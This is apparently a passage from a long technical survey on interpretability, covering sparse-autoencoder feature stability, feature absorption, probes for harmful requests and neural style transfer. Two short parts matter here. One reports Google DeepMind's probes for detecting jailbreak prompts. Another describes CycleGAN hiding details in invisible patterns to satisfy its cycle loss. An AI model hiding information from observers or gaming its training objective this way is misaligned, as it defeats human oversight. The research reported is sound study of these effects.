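The table also helps reconcile the theory with Paulo and Belrose's finding that the share of features that recur with another seed falls as the dictionary grows. The share falls in the table too, but the number of recurring features keeps rising. Larger dictionaries would produce this pattern if they contained more common features and a longer tail of features that vary between runs. More common features were also more likely to persist, as the theory predicts.

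The second prediction was that SAEs trained on different texts should share the features that are common in both. Between 26% and 59% of features matched across five collections of text. The baseline was *principal component analysis*, which finds the directions along which the data vary most. Usually about 1% of its directions matched, and at most 15%. Some of the five collections had texts in common, which may have raised the higher figures for SAEs, but even 26% is far above the typical baseline.

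The third prediction was about *feature splitting*, in which a broad feature in a small dictionary breaks into narrower ones in a larger one. Under the theory, the broad feature should return once the dictionary has room for it as well as the narrow ones. Peng and colleagues looked for single features that matched known categories of words, places and species. On average, dictionaries of the two largest sizes did best at every level, from broad categories to narrow ones. In Gemini, a feature for words beginning with "a" got worse as the dictionary grew and then recovered. The dip disappeared when the smaller dictionaries could use more features at a time, so too strict a limit on active features may have caused the splitting.

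Peng and colleagues think the Golden Gate Bridge feature may be a "molecule", a mixture of an atomic feature for the San Francisco area and one for the bridge itself. The features for Alcatraz and the Presidio would then have similar directions because they contain the same San Francisco part. A smaller dictionary for Claude had a broader San Francisco feature, which fits this account, but nobody has reported finding the separate parts in Claude.

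Embedding models are a limited test because they learn largely from matched pairs of texts, such as questions and answers, which makes them weaker evidence about unsupervised learning than next-word predictors. They also summarise a whole text, whereas most SAE research studies a language model's activation at each word. Features agreed much less between the two models than within one. Of the 131,072 features in the largest dictionaries, about 11,000 (8%) had a counterpart in the other model whose values correlated with theirs at 0.7 or more. The matched features included ones for trade tariffs and mechanical bearings.

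### What would decide between the readings

The recovery principle applies only to dictionaries close to the lowest possible error, so it is consistent with the results on artificial data, where three of the four designs missed most of the directions even though the dictionaries were the right size. The true directions, with the right ones active, would have explained nearly all the variance, so SAEs that explained 71% were far from the best solution. Whether the principle applies to SAEs for real models depends on how close they get to their optimum, which can't be determined from explained variance alone because nobody knows how high it could go.

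The simulation by Gerasimov and colleagues breaks a different condition of the uniqueness theorem, because twenty directions in one plane can't be clearly independent. If real models squeeze many concepts into small regions like this, those concepts have no unique directions for a larger dictionary to find. Researchers could test this by taking features that appear in only one small dictionary and looking for them in much larger ones trained from other seeds. Under the atomic theory, the real features among them should eventually turn up, but most never will if the axes are just an arbitrary result of each training run.

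Peng and colleagues suspect that the dictionaries for Claude allowed too few active features, and expect larger dictionaries with more active features to be cleaner. But in experiments by Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues, allowing more active features made TopK dictionaries less stable. Those dictionaries were much smaller than the ones for Claude, so the prediction could still be right despite these results. To test it fairly, researchers would have to fix the number of active features in advance, because otherwise they could blame any failure on having chosen the wrong number.

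Repeating the persistence tests on networks with random weights and on partly random dictionaries would also help. If features persisted just as well there, persistence would mostly reflect the structure of the text. That is unlikely, because stability collapsed in the random GPT-2, but this result came from a single model.

Some evidence goes against the simplest version of the theory, in which activations are plain sums of concepts. If that version were right, the features for "shovel" would stay active in "yellow shovel", and the features for "yellow" would be added to them. Bolik and colleagues found that wide SAEs combine features this way on artificial data, but that on real phrases, adding an adjective switches off some of the noun's features.

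## How well sparse-autoencoder features fit human concepts

A feature can recur in every training run and still match its description poorly. Readers will expect a feature called "trees" to be active on inputs that contain trees and on no others. Tests with spelling, labelled datasets and human judges show that features are often active on clear examples of a concept but inactive on other examples, sometimes for no obvious reason.

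### Precision and recall

*Precision* is the share of a feature's active cases that fall under the concept. *Recall* is the share of the concept's cases on which the feature is active. Suppose that 100 photographs in a collection contain a tree, and that a "tree" feature is active on 60 photographs, 54 of which contain one. Its precision is 54/60 = 0.90 and its recall is 54/100 = 0.54. The *F1 score* combines the two and is high only if both are high:

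$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

Here it is 0.675. Reading the inputs that most activate a feature can reveal poor precision but not poor recall, because the cases the feature misses are not among them.

Researchers sometimes use quite a low threshold for a match. *Tree SAE* (2026) counts a feature as representing a word's first letter if its F1 score is above 0.4. A feature with perfect precision would pass with a recall of just over 25%.

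### A feature for words that start with S

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied first letters, for which the correct label is always known. They trained a linear probe for each letter on the activations of Gemma-2-2B, then looked for the feature closest to each probe in dictionaries published by Google DeepMind. No dictionary matched the probes' F1 scores. Dictionaries with few features active at a time tended to have high precision and low recall, while those with many tended to have low precision and high recall.

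In one dictionary, a feature for words that start with S had an F1 score of 0.81. It was active on most such words but not on "short", even though the model can spell "short" and the S probe classified it correctly. A different feature, for variants of the word "short", was active instead. The cosine between its direction and the S probe was 0.12, about a fifth of the first feature's. But it was about five times as active, so it contributed about as much of the S direction.

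Switching off the "short" feature had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the word's first letter. The effect was no longer significant when Chanin and colleagues first removed the S direction from the feature. The "short" feature had therefore taken over the information that the word starts with S, which they call *feature absorption*.

A small example shows how the pressure for sparsity causes absorption. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" as (1, 0) and "short" as (0, 1). The activation for "sun" is (1, 0), and the activation for "short" is (1, 1), because it also starts with S. A dictionary with the two true directions needs both features to rebuild "short", each at 1, so the L1 penalty is 2λ. If the second direction is (0.71, 0.71) instead, that feature can rebuild "short" alone at 1.41, and the penalty falls to 1.41λ. The encoder only has to keep the S feature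 inactive on "short", which it can do by subtracting the second coordinate from the first.

In simulations by Chanin and colleagues, a dictionary recovered four independent features perfectly. When they made one feature occur only with another, absorption appeared. The recovery principle of Peng, Kleinberg and Garg doesn't cover this case, because "short" never occurs without "starts with S".

The linear probe classified "short" correctly, so the model has a good direction for words starting with S, and the error comes from the dictionary. Many human concepts also include narrower ones. Every oak is a tree, for example, so a "tree" feature might be inactive on oaks just because oaks have their own feature. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in all of the hundreds of dictionaries they tested, and more of it in larger and sparser ones. Their measure counts only clear cases in which a single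 feature takes over, so it probably misses some. They tested only spelling, so their results don't show how often absorption affects a concept such as deception.

Feature splitting can be less harmful. In another dictionary, one feature was active on words starting with a lowercase "l" and another on words starting with a capital "L". Anyone who knows about both can combine them. Other splits are much harder to interpret. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) describes dictionaries that split one yes-or-no property, the order of two names in a sentence, into ten or more features. Each feature was active on a small set of sentences with nothing obvious in common. Dictionaries trained with other seeds or on other data contained similar features more often than expected by chance, so overfitting can't fully explain the split.

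### Similar texts that don't activate a feature

Most features have no answer key like the alphabet, so Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested recall without one. They showed a language model 15 passages that activated a feature and asked it to write ten similar ones. The feature's *sensitivity* was the share of the new passages that activated it.

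A feature's sensitivity is the share of new passages resembling its real examples that activate it. In a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma-2-2B, most of the features tested did well. But of the 1,347 features whose descriptions scored at least 0.9 on a standard test, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. To check the new passages, people compared them with a feature's real examples without knowing where each passage came from. They rated 79% of the passages that failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of the passages that did activate it, so most of the failures seem genuine.

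The true share of features with poor recall is probably higher than 6%. Tian and colleagues excluded almost four-fifths of the features they sampled because they were too rare or didn't respond to shortened versions of their own examples. The new passages also imitated those examples, so the test couldn't show whether a feature missed parts of the concept that the examples left out. Average sensitivity was lower in larger dictionaries.

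### 113 labelled concepts

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested features on concepts that people had labelled. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline was on the front page, whether an athlete plays basketball and whether one sentence follows logically from another. For each task, they chose the 16 or 128 features whose average values differed most between the two classes and trained a linear classifier on them. This is sparse probing with several features instead of one. They compared the results with those of five standard kinds of classifier trained directly on the activations of Gemma-2-9B.

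When many methods are compared, one will often score best by luck, so Kantamneni and colleagues chose the best method for each task on one set of examples and measured its AUROC on another. They did this with and without feature-based probes among the candidates. With plenty of balanced data, they chose a feature-based probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including these probes slightly lowered the average AUROC.

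They had expected this, because features lose some of the information in an activation. They thought features might help when a good direction is hard to learn from the labels, so they also tried four harder conditions.

| Condition | What changed | Result for feature-based probes |
|---|---|---|
| Few examples | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
| Unequal classes | 5% to 95% of examples positive | No average gain |
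| Wrong labels | Up to half of the training labels flipped | No better than ordinary logistic regression |
| Shifted data | Test examples in another language or with altered names, for instance | Often worse than ordinary logistic regression |

Tests on shifted data show most clearly where a feature stops matching a concept. A single feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after the text was translated into French, because it wasn't active on the French phrase at all. In every other language tested, it was less active on the phrase than in English. A language model had described the feature as responding to "mentions of living rooms", which is accurate for English text but not across languages.

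A commenter on Kantamneni and Engels's blog post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, argued that even a perfect dictionary might fail this test. All the tasks used the same layer, where the model might not represent every concept. Some tasks might also combine more of the model's own concepts than a limited set of features can cover, whereas a classifier on the raw activations can combine as many as it needs. This is a reasonable defence of dictionaries as descriptions of a model. But if the argument is right, many human concepts don't correspond to just a few of the model's own, which makes it unlikely that each has a single matching feature.

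### Harmful requests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a concept useful for safety, whether a user is asking for something harmful. Some harmful prompts included *jailbreaks*, texts meant to get around a model's safety training. Some harmless prompts contained harmful text but asked only for something like a word count. The researchers trained probes on about 4,000 prompts, then tested the probes on other datasets with new jailbreaks.

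An ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 in training and 0.999 on the new data. No single feature fit even the training data as well. A probe using about 20 features did, but it performed distinctly worse on the new data. Training the dictionary further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. The team had expected the feature-based probe to do better on new data, because a probe that uses a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns. Partly because of these results, the team decided in 2025 to give research on sparse autoencoders lower priority.

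Smith and colleagues suggest several explanations. Harmful intent might not be a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts. The dictionary might lack some of the directions needed, and linear probes trained on the rebuilt activations did score 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the new data. The dictionary's features might also capture accidental patterns as well as they capture the real concept, in which case using few features would not protect against learning those patterns.

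The features did help the researchers find a flaw in their data. A feature that responded to question marks was one of the best at telling the two classes apart, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. They removed this difference before training the final probes, so the linear probe's success is partly due to the sparse autoencoder.

### Known and unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that these failures come from using sparse autoencoders for the wrong purpose. In every failed task, someone names a concept in advance and then tries to detect or change it. The method succeeds when the task is to discover the concepts, such as finding out what makes people click on a headline. A sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of an activation can't contain more information than the original, which puts the method at a disadvantage on known concepts,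 but an ordinary probe can't list concepts that nobody has thought of.

A sparse-autoencoder feature that covers half of a concept can still suggest that concept to a researcher, who can then collect labels and train a probe. This is a good reason to keep using dictionaries, though it doesn't make their features fit human concepts any better. The negative results still apply to someone who wants a system to pursue a particular concept, because they have already named it and don't need a dictionary to find it.

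The advantage in discovery may also be smaller than it looks. Kantamneni and colleagues began to suspect errors in a well-known grammar dataset after finding a feature that seemed to mark ungrammatical sentences. The majority vote of three language models differed from about 25% of the dataset's labels. The researchers later found that ordinary logistic regression could expose the same errors, although the features made them easier to notice.

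### Why descriptions can score too well

A description can score almost perfectly even if its feature has poor recall, when the test is whether a language model can use the description to tell 50 passages that activate the feature from 50 that don't. Suppose 1% of all passages mention trees, and a "tree" feature is active on half of those and on nothing else. All 50 active passages mention trees, so the language model classifies them correctly. Only about 0.5% of the inactive passages mention trees, so a random 50 of them will usually include none. The description then scores close to 100%, although the feature misses half of the passages that mention trees.

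*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviews 138 studies and grades the kinds of evidence for a feature's description. It rates selected examples that activate the feature as weak evidence on their own, and correct predictions on unseen examples as stronger evidence. The strongest tests include counterexamples and near misses.

As with neurons, a description can also depend on which examples the language model sees. In *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders*, Shin and Kim (2026) based each feature's description on the ten sentences that activated it most. One feature responded to a football club, a warship and a Greek hero, all called Ajax. If the top ten sentences had all been about football, the description would probably have been "football club".

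Averaging the scores over a whole dictionary can hide its worst features. Smith and colleagues describe an extreme case in which most features respond to particular pairs of words, while a few meaningless ones alone reconstruct the activations. The average score would be excellent, so they recommend weighting each feature's score by how often the feature is active.

Low description scores can also mislead. Tian and colleagues looked at features with high sensitivity and low description scores, and most seemed interpretable, so the scoring was probably wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

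Labelled data don't solve the problem if the labels correlate with something trivial. Another of their features distinguished ChatGPT's writing from human writing with an AUROC of 0.82, but the feature responded mainly to punctuation, and the ChatGPT texts in the dataset ended with a full stop more often than the human ones.

### Image features and human judges

In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) asked whether different measures of interpretability agree for images. They trained 27 dictionaries, one for each combination of three designs, three image models and three sets of photographs.

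Their main score adapts the method Bills and colleagues used for neurons so that it works with pictures. A captioning model describes each of 16 parts of a picture, and a language model then uses these captions to describe the feature and predict its activations.

To check the score, researchers had 16 people do a similar task for two features, which responded to branches and to water. Across 14 pictures, the people's scores and the language model's had a correlation of 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). The interval is wide, so this is weak evidence that the score can replace human judges.

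The dictionaries rebuilt the activations well, with explained variance between 0.89 and 0.99, but their average scores were only 0.02 to 0.43. The score did not correlate strongly with explained variance or any other measure, including one designed to detect whether a feature has a single meaning. Only three pairs of measures had an absolute correlation of at least 0.6. All three concerned sparsity and the geometry of the dictionary's directions, and two of the correlations had the opposite sign from what the researchers expected.

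Some of the scores may be low because the captioning model leaves out visual detail. People judged only two features, so the study can't show which measure is closest to human judgment. Still, the study is a good reason not to pick a dictionary by one of these measures and assume that people will find its features clearer.

### Days of the week on a circle

Some concepts do not fit a single direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, 2024) grouped sparse-autoencoder features with similar directions, then rebuilt activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week and the months of the year appeared in order around circles. By changing activations on these circles, they found evidence that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the circles to calculate with dates, such as working out which day comes two days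 after Monday.

Two dimensions could just be two separate concepts, so Engels and colleagues call a representation *irreducible* if no rotation can split it into parts that are statistically independent or that are never active together. Latitude and longitude might be statistically independent, and breeds of dog might never be active together. A circle can't be split in either way, because a point's position along one axis leaves only two possible positions along the other.

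Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1. The direction that points at Wednesday gives these scores:

| Day | Score |
|---|---|
| Wednesday | 1 |
| Tuesday, Thursday | 0.62 |
| Monday, Friday | −0.22 |
| Sunday, Saturday | −0.90 |

A threshold of 0.8 along Wednesday's direction picks out Wednesday, and the other days have directions that work equally well. But no single direction represents "one day later". The linear representation hypothesis requires all seven one-day steps to point the same way, whereas the step from Monday to Tuesday is 51 degrees from the step from Tuesday to Wednesday, and the seven steps add up to zero. Engels and colleagues still call such a representation linear in a looser sense, because it lies in a plane.

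They also reported that the circle represents time continuously, with a time late in the day shifting the activation towards the next day. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found little support for this. When they moved Llama-3.1-8B's activation around the circle at an early layer, the output hardly changed near each day's position and changed quickly in between. The change was smoother at a late layer, where they expect activations to represent the coming output more than the day itself.

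In the same model, the time of day shifted the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases like "very rainy" shifted it about as much as the time of day did. Moving the activation towards the next day hardly affected the hour that the model predicted. Activations from ordinary web text also clustered around the seven days, with none in between. So the days behave like seven separate concepts, each with its own direction, arranged in a circle.

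### Curves cut into pieces

Years, temperatures and colours vary more gradually than days. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) found that activations for these concepts in Llama-3.1-8B lie along curves or curved surfaces. The researchers name three ways a sparse autoencoder could represent such a curve: with a small, fixed group of features that act as its coordinates (*capture*), with a separate feature for each piece of the curve (*shattering*), or with many overlapping features (*dilution*).

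On artificial data, dictionaries with very few active features shattered the curves, those with many diluted them, and capture occurred in between. In Llama, all five designs tested produced dilution. Among the features for calendar years, some were active once every ten years, matching the last digit, and others carried information about the decade. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary by Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the study, gives an example for temperature. A feature described as "Cold weather and its effects" is active at one end of the curve, and one for extreme heat is active at the other. Both descriptions may be accurate, but neither feature represents temperature as a whole.

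Bhalla and colleagues point out that a curve can be divided into features in many equally good ways, which may help explain why dictionaries differ between training runs. They were able to regroup some of the pieces by checking which features tend to be active together and which exclude each other. Similarity between directions, which Engels and colleagues had used, didn't recover the groups. Bhalla and colleagues say their own method is still unreliable because many features respond to more than one thing.

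For yes-or-no concepts, these results are only weak evidence against the idea that each concept has one direction. The linear probe for harmful requests worked almost perfectly even though no single feature did. The idea fits less well for concepts that vary by degree. Suppose that temperatures lie on a half-circle, with cold at (−1, 0), mild at (0, 1) and hot at (1, 0). The direction (1, 0) ranks every temperature correctly, so a probe along it would look perfect. But as the temperature rises from cold, the activation at first moves at right angles to that direction. The point (3, 0) also scores three times as high as the hottest real temperature, although it is far from the curve and doesn't represent any temperature.

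## Style transfer and editing along a direction

A direction can rank every example correctly and still work poorly for editing. If a model places temperatures along a half-circle, for instance, a straight direction can rank them in order, but moving a point in that direction takes it off the half-circle. Editing is therefore a stricter test of whether a model has separated a concept from everything else, because a good edit changes only that concept. Researchers have tried editing most often with pictures, beginning with photographs repainted in the style of a famous artist.

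### Repainting a photograph

Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style*, combined a photograph of the riverfront in Tübingen with paintings by Turner, van Gogh, Munch, Picasso and Kandinsky. They used VGG-19, an image classifier trained on labelled photographs, and kept its weights fixed. Starting from an image of random noise, they adjusted the pixels until the image's activations matched the photograph's in one respect and the painting's in another.

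Write $F^l_{ik}$ for the activation of channel $i$ at position $k$ in layer $l$ for the new picture, and $P^l_{ik}$ for the same activation for the photograph. The *content loss* compares the two position by position:

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,k}\left(F^l_{ik}-P^l_{ik}\right)^2 .$$

Gatys and colleagues computed it at a fairly late layer, which preserves the objects and their arrangement but not the exact pixels.

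For style they used the *Gram matrix*. Its entry for channels $i$ and $j$ is the dot product of the two channels' activations over all positions:

$$G^l_{ij}=\sum_k F^l_{ik}F^l_{jk}.$$

Let $A^l$ be the painting's Gram matrix at a layer with $N_l$ channels and $M_l$ positions. The layer's contribution to the *style loss* is

$$E_l=\frac{1}{4N_l^2M_l^2}\sum_{i,j}\left(G^l_{ij}-A^l_{ij}\right)^2,$$

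and the style loss is the average of $E_l$ over five layers, from early to late. Gradient descent then changes the pixels to reduce a weighted sum of the content loss and the style loss. The result shows the houses and the river in the painting's colours and brush strokes.

Gatys and colleagues concluded that the network's representations of content and style are separable, but acknowledged that usually no picture exactly matches both the content of a photograph and the style of a painting. Weighting either one heavily leaves little of the other. So "separable" here means that the two losses can be traded off smoothly, which is weaker than being able to change one without affecting the other.

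### What a Gram matrix keeps

In an invented example, a layer has four positions, numbered from left to right, and two channels, one that responds to blue and one that responds to swirls.

| Picture | Blue | Swirls | Blue with blue | Swirls with swirls | Blue with swirls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue swirls on the left | 2, 1, 0, 0 | 2, 1, 0, 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Blue swirls on the right | 0, 0, 1, 2 | 0, 0, 1, 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
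| Blue on the left, swirls on the right | 2, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 2 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The last three columns are the entries of the Gram matrix. The first two pictures have the same matrix, so the style loss between them is zero. The loss between the first and third is (25 + 25)/256, or about 0.2, because the "blue with swirls" entry appears twice in the matrix. The matrix therefore depends on whether the blue areas swirl but not on where they are. It also loses some information about how strong each response is. For a single channel, the values 2, 2, 2, 2 and 4, 0, 0, 0 both give 16, so an even wash of colour gives the same entry as one intense patch.

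Why should this capture style? Li, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Demystifying Neural Style Transfer*, answered by rewriting the loss. Let $f_k$ be the list of all channels' activations at position $k$ of the new picture, and $s_k$ the same list for the painting. Then, leaving out the layer label,

$$\sum_{i,j}(G_{ij}-A_{ij})^2=\sum_{k,k'}\left[(f_k\cdot f_{k'})^2+(s_k\cdot s_{k'})^2-2(f_k\cdot s_{k'})^2\right].$$

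With every position as one sample, the right-hand side compares how similar the samples are within each picture with how similar they are between the two pictures. This is a case of *maximum mean discrepancy*, a standard measure of the distance between two distributions. Some versions are zero only if the distributions are identical, but the version with squared dot products compares only the average products of pairs of channels. To assess how realistic generated pictures are, *Gram-MMD* (2026) describes the texture of each picture by its Gram matrix and then measures the discrepancy between sets of pictures.

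Li and colleagues also tried simpler statistics. Matching only each channel's average gave results of comparable quality, with thicker strokes, and matching averages and standard deviations also worked. Neither method would distinguish the three pictures in the table. This may not matter much in a real network, since a later layer can have a channel for blue swirls. According to *In the light of feature distributions* (2021), matching means and variances still leaves differences in higher-order statistics, such as how lopsided a distribution is.

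### How much of the result comes from training

VGG-19 learned from human labels, so we can learn little about unsupervised learning from its success at style transfer. *Sensory Optimization* (Evans, 2019) argues that because the classifier had seen very little art, whatever it uses to describe paintings must come from features that are useful for recognising ordinary objects. That's a reasonable inference, but experiments with untrained networks weaken it.

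He, Wang and Hopcroft (2016), in *A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation*, replaced VGG's weights with random numbers and got pictures comparable to the trained network's, though the trained network produced slightly smoother lines. At each layer they drew several random sets of weights and kept the one that best rebuilt a photograph of a monkey, so the weights weren't entirely random. They also took the content from an early layer, which retains almost everything about a photograph, so the content part of their method needed no concept of a house or a river.

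*Texture Synthesis Using Shallow Convolutional Networks with Random Filters* (Ustyuzhaninov, Brendel and colleagues, 2016) used only a single layer of random filters, in eight sizes from 3 to 55 pixels wide. Textures made by matching the layer's Gram matrix often rivalled those from the trained VGG. For very regular patterns such as brick walls they were sometimes better, though they varied less from one attempt to the next. Gatys and colleagues had earlier found that random networks produced only noise, but both of the later groups suspect that this was due to how the earlier experiment scaled the loss. Most of these comparisons relied on looking at the pictures, so they are imprecise. Still, much of the effect seems to come from the Gram matrix itself. Almost any large set of local filters will describe texture if one adds up the responses and ignores their positions.

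*Splicing ViT Features for Semantic Appearance Transfer* (Tumanyan, Bar-Tal and colleagues, 2022) provides the best evidence from a network trained without labels. They used a DINO model, which divides a picture into patches and computes a vector for each patch, plus one summary vector for the whole picture. They used the summary vector to represent the picture's appearance, and a table of the cosine similarities between the patch vectors to represent its structure. Repeated attempts to rebuild a picture from the summary vector alone produced similar parts, but stretched, moved or flipped.

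They then trained a generator on just two pictures to produce an image with the structure of one and the appearance of the other. It transferred a spotted cow's coat to a red cow, and the flowers around the spotted cow to the grass around the red one. In another case, it transferred the colours of one duck to the corresponding body parts of five ducks. The Gram matrix is poorly suited to this because it doesn't record which region has which texture.

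A network trained without labels can contain the information needed to separate appearance from structure. But Tumanyan and colleagues chose which quantities to call appearance and structure after studying what each one preserved. Gatys and colleagues similarly chose to treat position as part of content. The disentanglement theorem implies that researchers can't make this choice from data alone. Neither method gives a direction for style. The Gram matrix multiplies activations together, and DINO's structure is a table of similarities, so neither closely fits the linear representation hypothesis.

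### Texture and an art historian's idea of style

*A Learned Representation For Artistic Style* (2016) describes the goal of style transfer as vague by nature, because nobody has precisely defined similarity in style. Even whether style includes colour is a matter of choice. The original method transfers van Gogh's colours as well as his brush strokes to a picture of a farmhouse, and *Preserving Color in Neural Artistic Style Transfer* (2016) offers two ways to keep the farmhouse's own colours for people who want only the brush strokes.

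Art theorists include much more than texture in style. *Geometric Style Transfer* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2020) cites John Willats, who distinguished how an artist makes marks from how the artist arranges things in space. Ancient Egyptian paintings, reliefs and sculptures have very different surfaces, but the same unnatural poses make the style recognisable in all of them. Modigliani's long faces are also part of his style, and matching texture statistics would not reproduce them.

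Liu and colleagues therefore warped the photograph to fit the shapes in the painting before transferring the texture. They showed 50 people the painting and the outputs of two methods, and asked which two of the three pictures were most alike. People matched the warped version with the painting about 81% of the time, compared with at most 16% for any method that transferred only texture. The outputs of the texture methods usually looked more like each other than like the painting. The test probably exaggerates the role of style, because people may have been matching outlines. The warp moves the photographed object onto the painted one, and the output has the painting's dimensions. Still, the test shows that a picture can have nearly the right texture statistics and not look much like the painting it imitates.

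Scholars who study paintings closely have even stricter standards. *Recovery of underdrawings and ghost-paintings via style transfer* (2021) points out that they examine small details of brushwork, contour and paint thickness, so a picture that merely looks "in the style of" an artist is of little use to them.

Larger models with some knowledge of art come closer to the historian's concept. In *Does AI See like Art Historians?*, Limpijankit, Alshomary and colleagues (2026) studied models that take both pictures and text. They cut artworks into patches and used a method similar to a sparse autoencoder to decompose the models' activations into 128 directions. Six art historians, all members of the research team, looked at the patches that scored highest on each direction and judged 93 of the 128 directions to be reasonably coherent.

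The historians then looked at 50 works along with random controls and directions the model associated with the style it had named, without knowing which were which. They rated 22 of the model's 75 directions (29%) as irrelevant to that style, compared with more than 90% of the controls. They disagreed with the model partly because it relied too much on subject matter. For example, it associated trees and forests with Romanticism much more strongly than the historians did. Romantic painters did paint a lot of trees, so a forest is a useful clue to the style, but it isn't enough to make a picture Romantic.

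The historians agreed only moderately with each other about the style of each work, and about as much with the dataset's labels, so no direction could match all of their judgments. These models also learned from text about pictures, so their partial success isn't evidence that a direction for "Romantic" would emerge from images alone.

### Two collections of pictures and no pairs

Another approach tries to learn a style from the difference between two collections, such as Monet's paintings and landscape photographs, instead of defining it. *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (Zhu, Park and colleagues, 2017) introduced *CycleGAN*, the best-known method of this kind. One network, $G$, turns pictures from collection X into pictures like those in Y, and another, $F$, does the reverse. For each collection, a further network learns to distinguish translated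 pictures from real ones, and $G$ and $F$ learn to produce pictures that these networks classify as real.

Fooling it isn't enough. $G$ could turn each photograph into a convincing Monet of some other scene, and infinitely many translations would give the right overall mix of pictures. This is the identifiability problem from the example of height and greenness. The remedy is a *cycle loss*, which penalises a picture for changing when it goes there and back:

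$$\mathbb{E}_x\lVert F(G(x))-x\rVert_1+\mathbb{E}_y\lVert G(F(y))-y\rVert_1 .$$

When people were shown a real aerial photograph and one that CycleGAN had generated from a map, they picked the generated one as real in 26.8% of trials. The rate would be 50% if they could not tell the two apart, and it was at most 2.1% for the other methods trained without paired images. CycleGAN often succeeded at changing colour or texture but had little success at changing shape. For example, it hardly changed the picture when used to turn dogs into cats.

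A failure more relevant to concepts is that CycleGAN sometimes swapped the labels for trees and buildings when translating street photographs into maps of labelled regions. The losses hardly discourage this, because if $G$ swaps the labels and $F$ swaps them back, every photograph returns intact, and the swapped map may still look plausible. The network had separated trees from buildings, but nothing in the two collections showed which label belonged to which. Zhu and colleagues think fixing this may require some labelled examples. Similarly, the network often turned Monet's daytime scenes into photographs of sunsets until they added a third loss that discouraged needless changes of colour.

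The cycle loss also has a loophole. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) found it in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* by training CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. When the model turned a photograph into a map and back again, the reconstructed photograph had details that the map didn't seem to contain. For example, the black dots on one white roof reappeared in exactly the right places, even though the roof was plain grey on the map.

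A map leaves out the colours of roofs and the positions of trees, so many photographs correspond to the same map, and a map with no hidden information can't be turned back into the original photograph. The network still met the cycle loss by storing the missing details in the map as a faint, fine-grained pattern that people can't see. Adding random noise of about 1% of the brightness range to the map changed the recovered photograph almost as much as any amount of noise could. Ordinary JPEG compression of the map prevented the recovery altogether.

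The hidden pattern contained something like a direction for "tree". Chu and colleagues edited a tree into a field at one place, then at another, and recorded how the map changed each time. When they added both changes to the original map, the recovered photograph had both trees. But adding either change to a different map didn't reliably produce a tree and sometimes produced errors. So changes that can be added together in one picture may not transfer to another, and these changes lay in a pattern unrelated to how a map shows trees.

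### Moving along a direction in an image generator

Image generators like the one in which Bau and colleagues switched off tree units start from a list of random numbers, called the *latent code*. Moving the code along a direction changes the picture gradually. *InterFaceGAN* (2020) does this for faces in three steps.

1. Generate many faces and have a classifier, trained on human labels, decide which ones have an attribute such as glasses.
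2. Fit a flat boundary, or *hyperplane*, between the codes of the faces with glasses and those without.
3. Take the unit vector $n$ at right angles to the boundary, and replace the code $z$ with $z+\alpha n$ for some step size $\alpha$.

Editing along a direction can change a face's age, gender, expression, glasses or pose, and can even repair errors that the generator made. The labels are used only to find the direction, so these edits are evidence that a generator trained without labels for these attributes represents them roughly linearly. *InterFaceGAN* goes further and concludes that learning to generate faces produces a "disentangled" representation. That seems too strong, because the attributes tend to occur together. Older people wear glasses more often than younger ones, so a direction for age may also add glasses.

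Suppose that the unit directions for age and for glasses have a cosine of 0.5. A step of 2 along the age direction then raises the glasses score by 1. The usual correction is to subtract the overlap:

$$n_{\text{age}}-(n_{\text{age}}\cdot n_{\text{glasses}})\,n_{\text{glasses}} .$$

Moving along this vector leaves the glasses score unchanged, but the same change in the age score now takes a longer step, about 2.3. Larger steps are more likely to reach codes for which the generator makes poor pictures. The correction also works only for side effects that someone has labelled, and holding the glasses score constant doesn't guarantee that glasses stay out of the picture.

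The uncorrected direction isn't obviously wrong, either. Adding glasses makes sense if the user wants a typical older person, but probably not if they want the same person some years later. People use "older" for both, and there is no way to tell from the photographs which one a user means.

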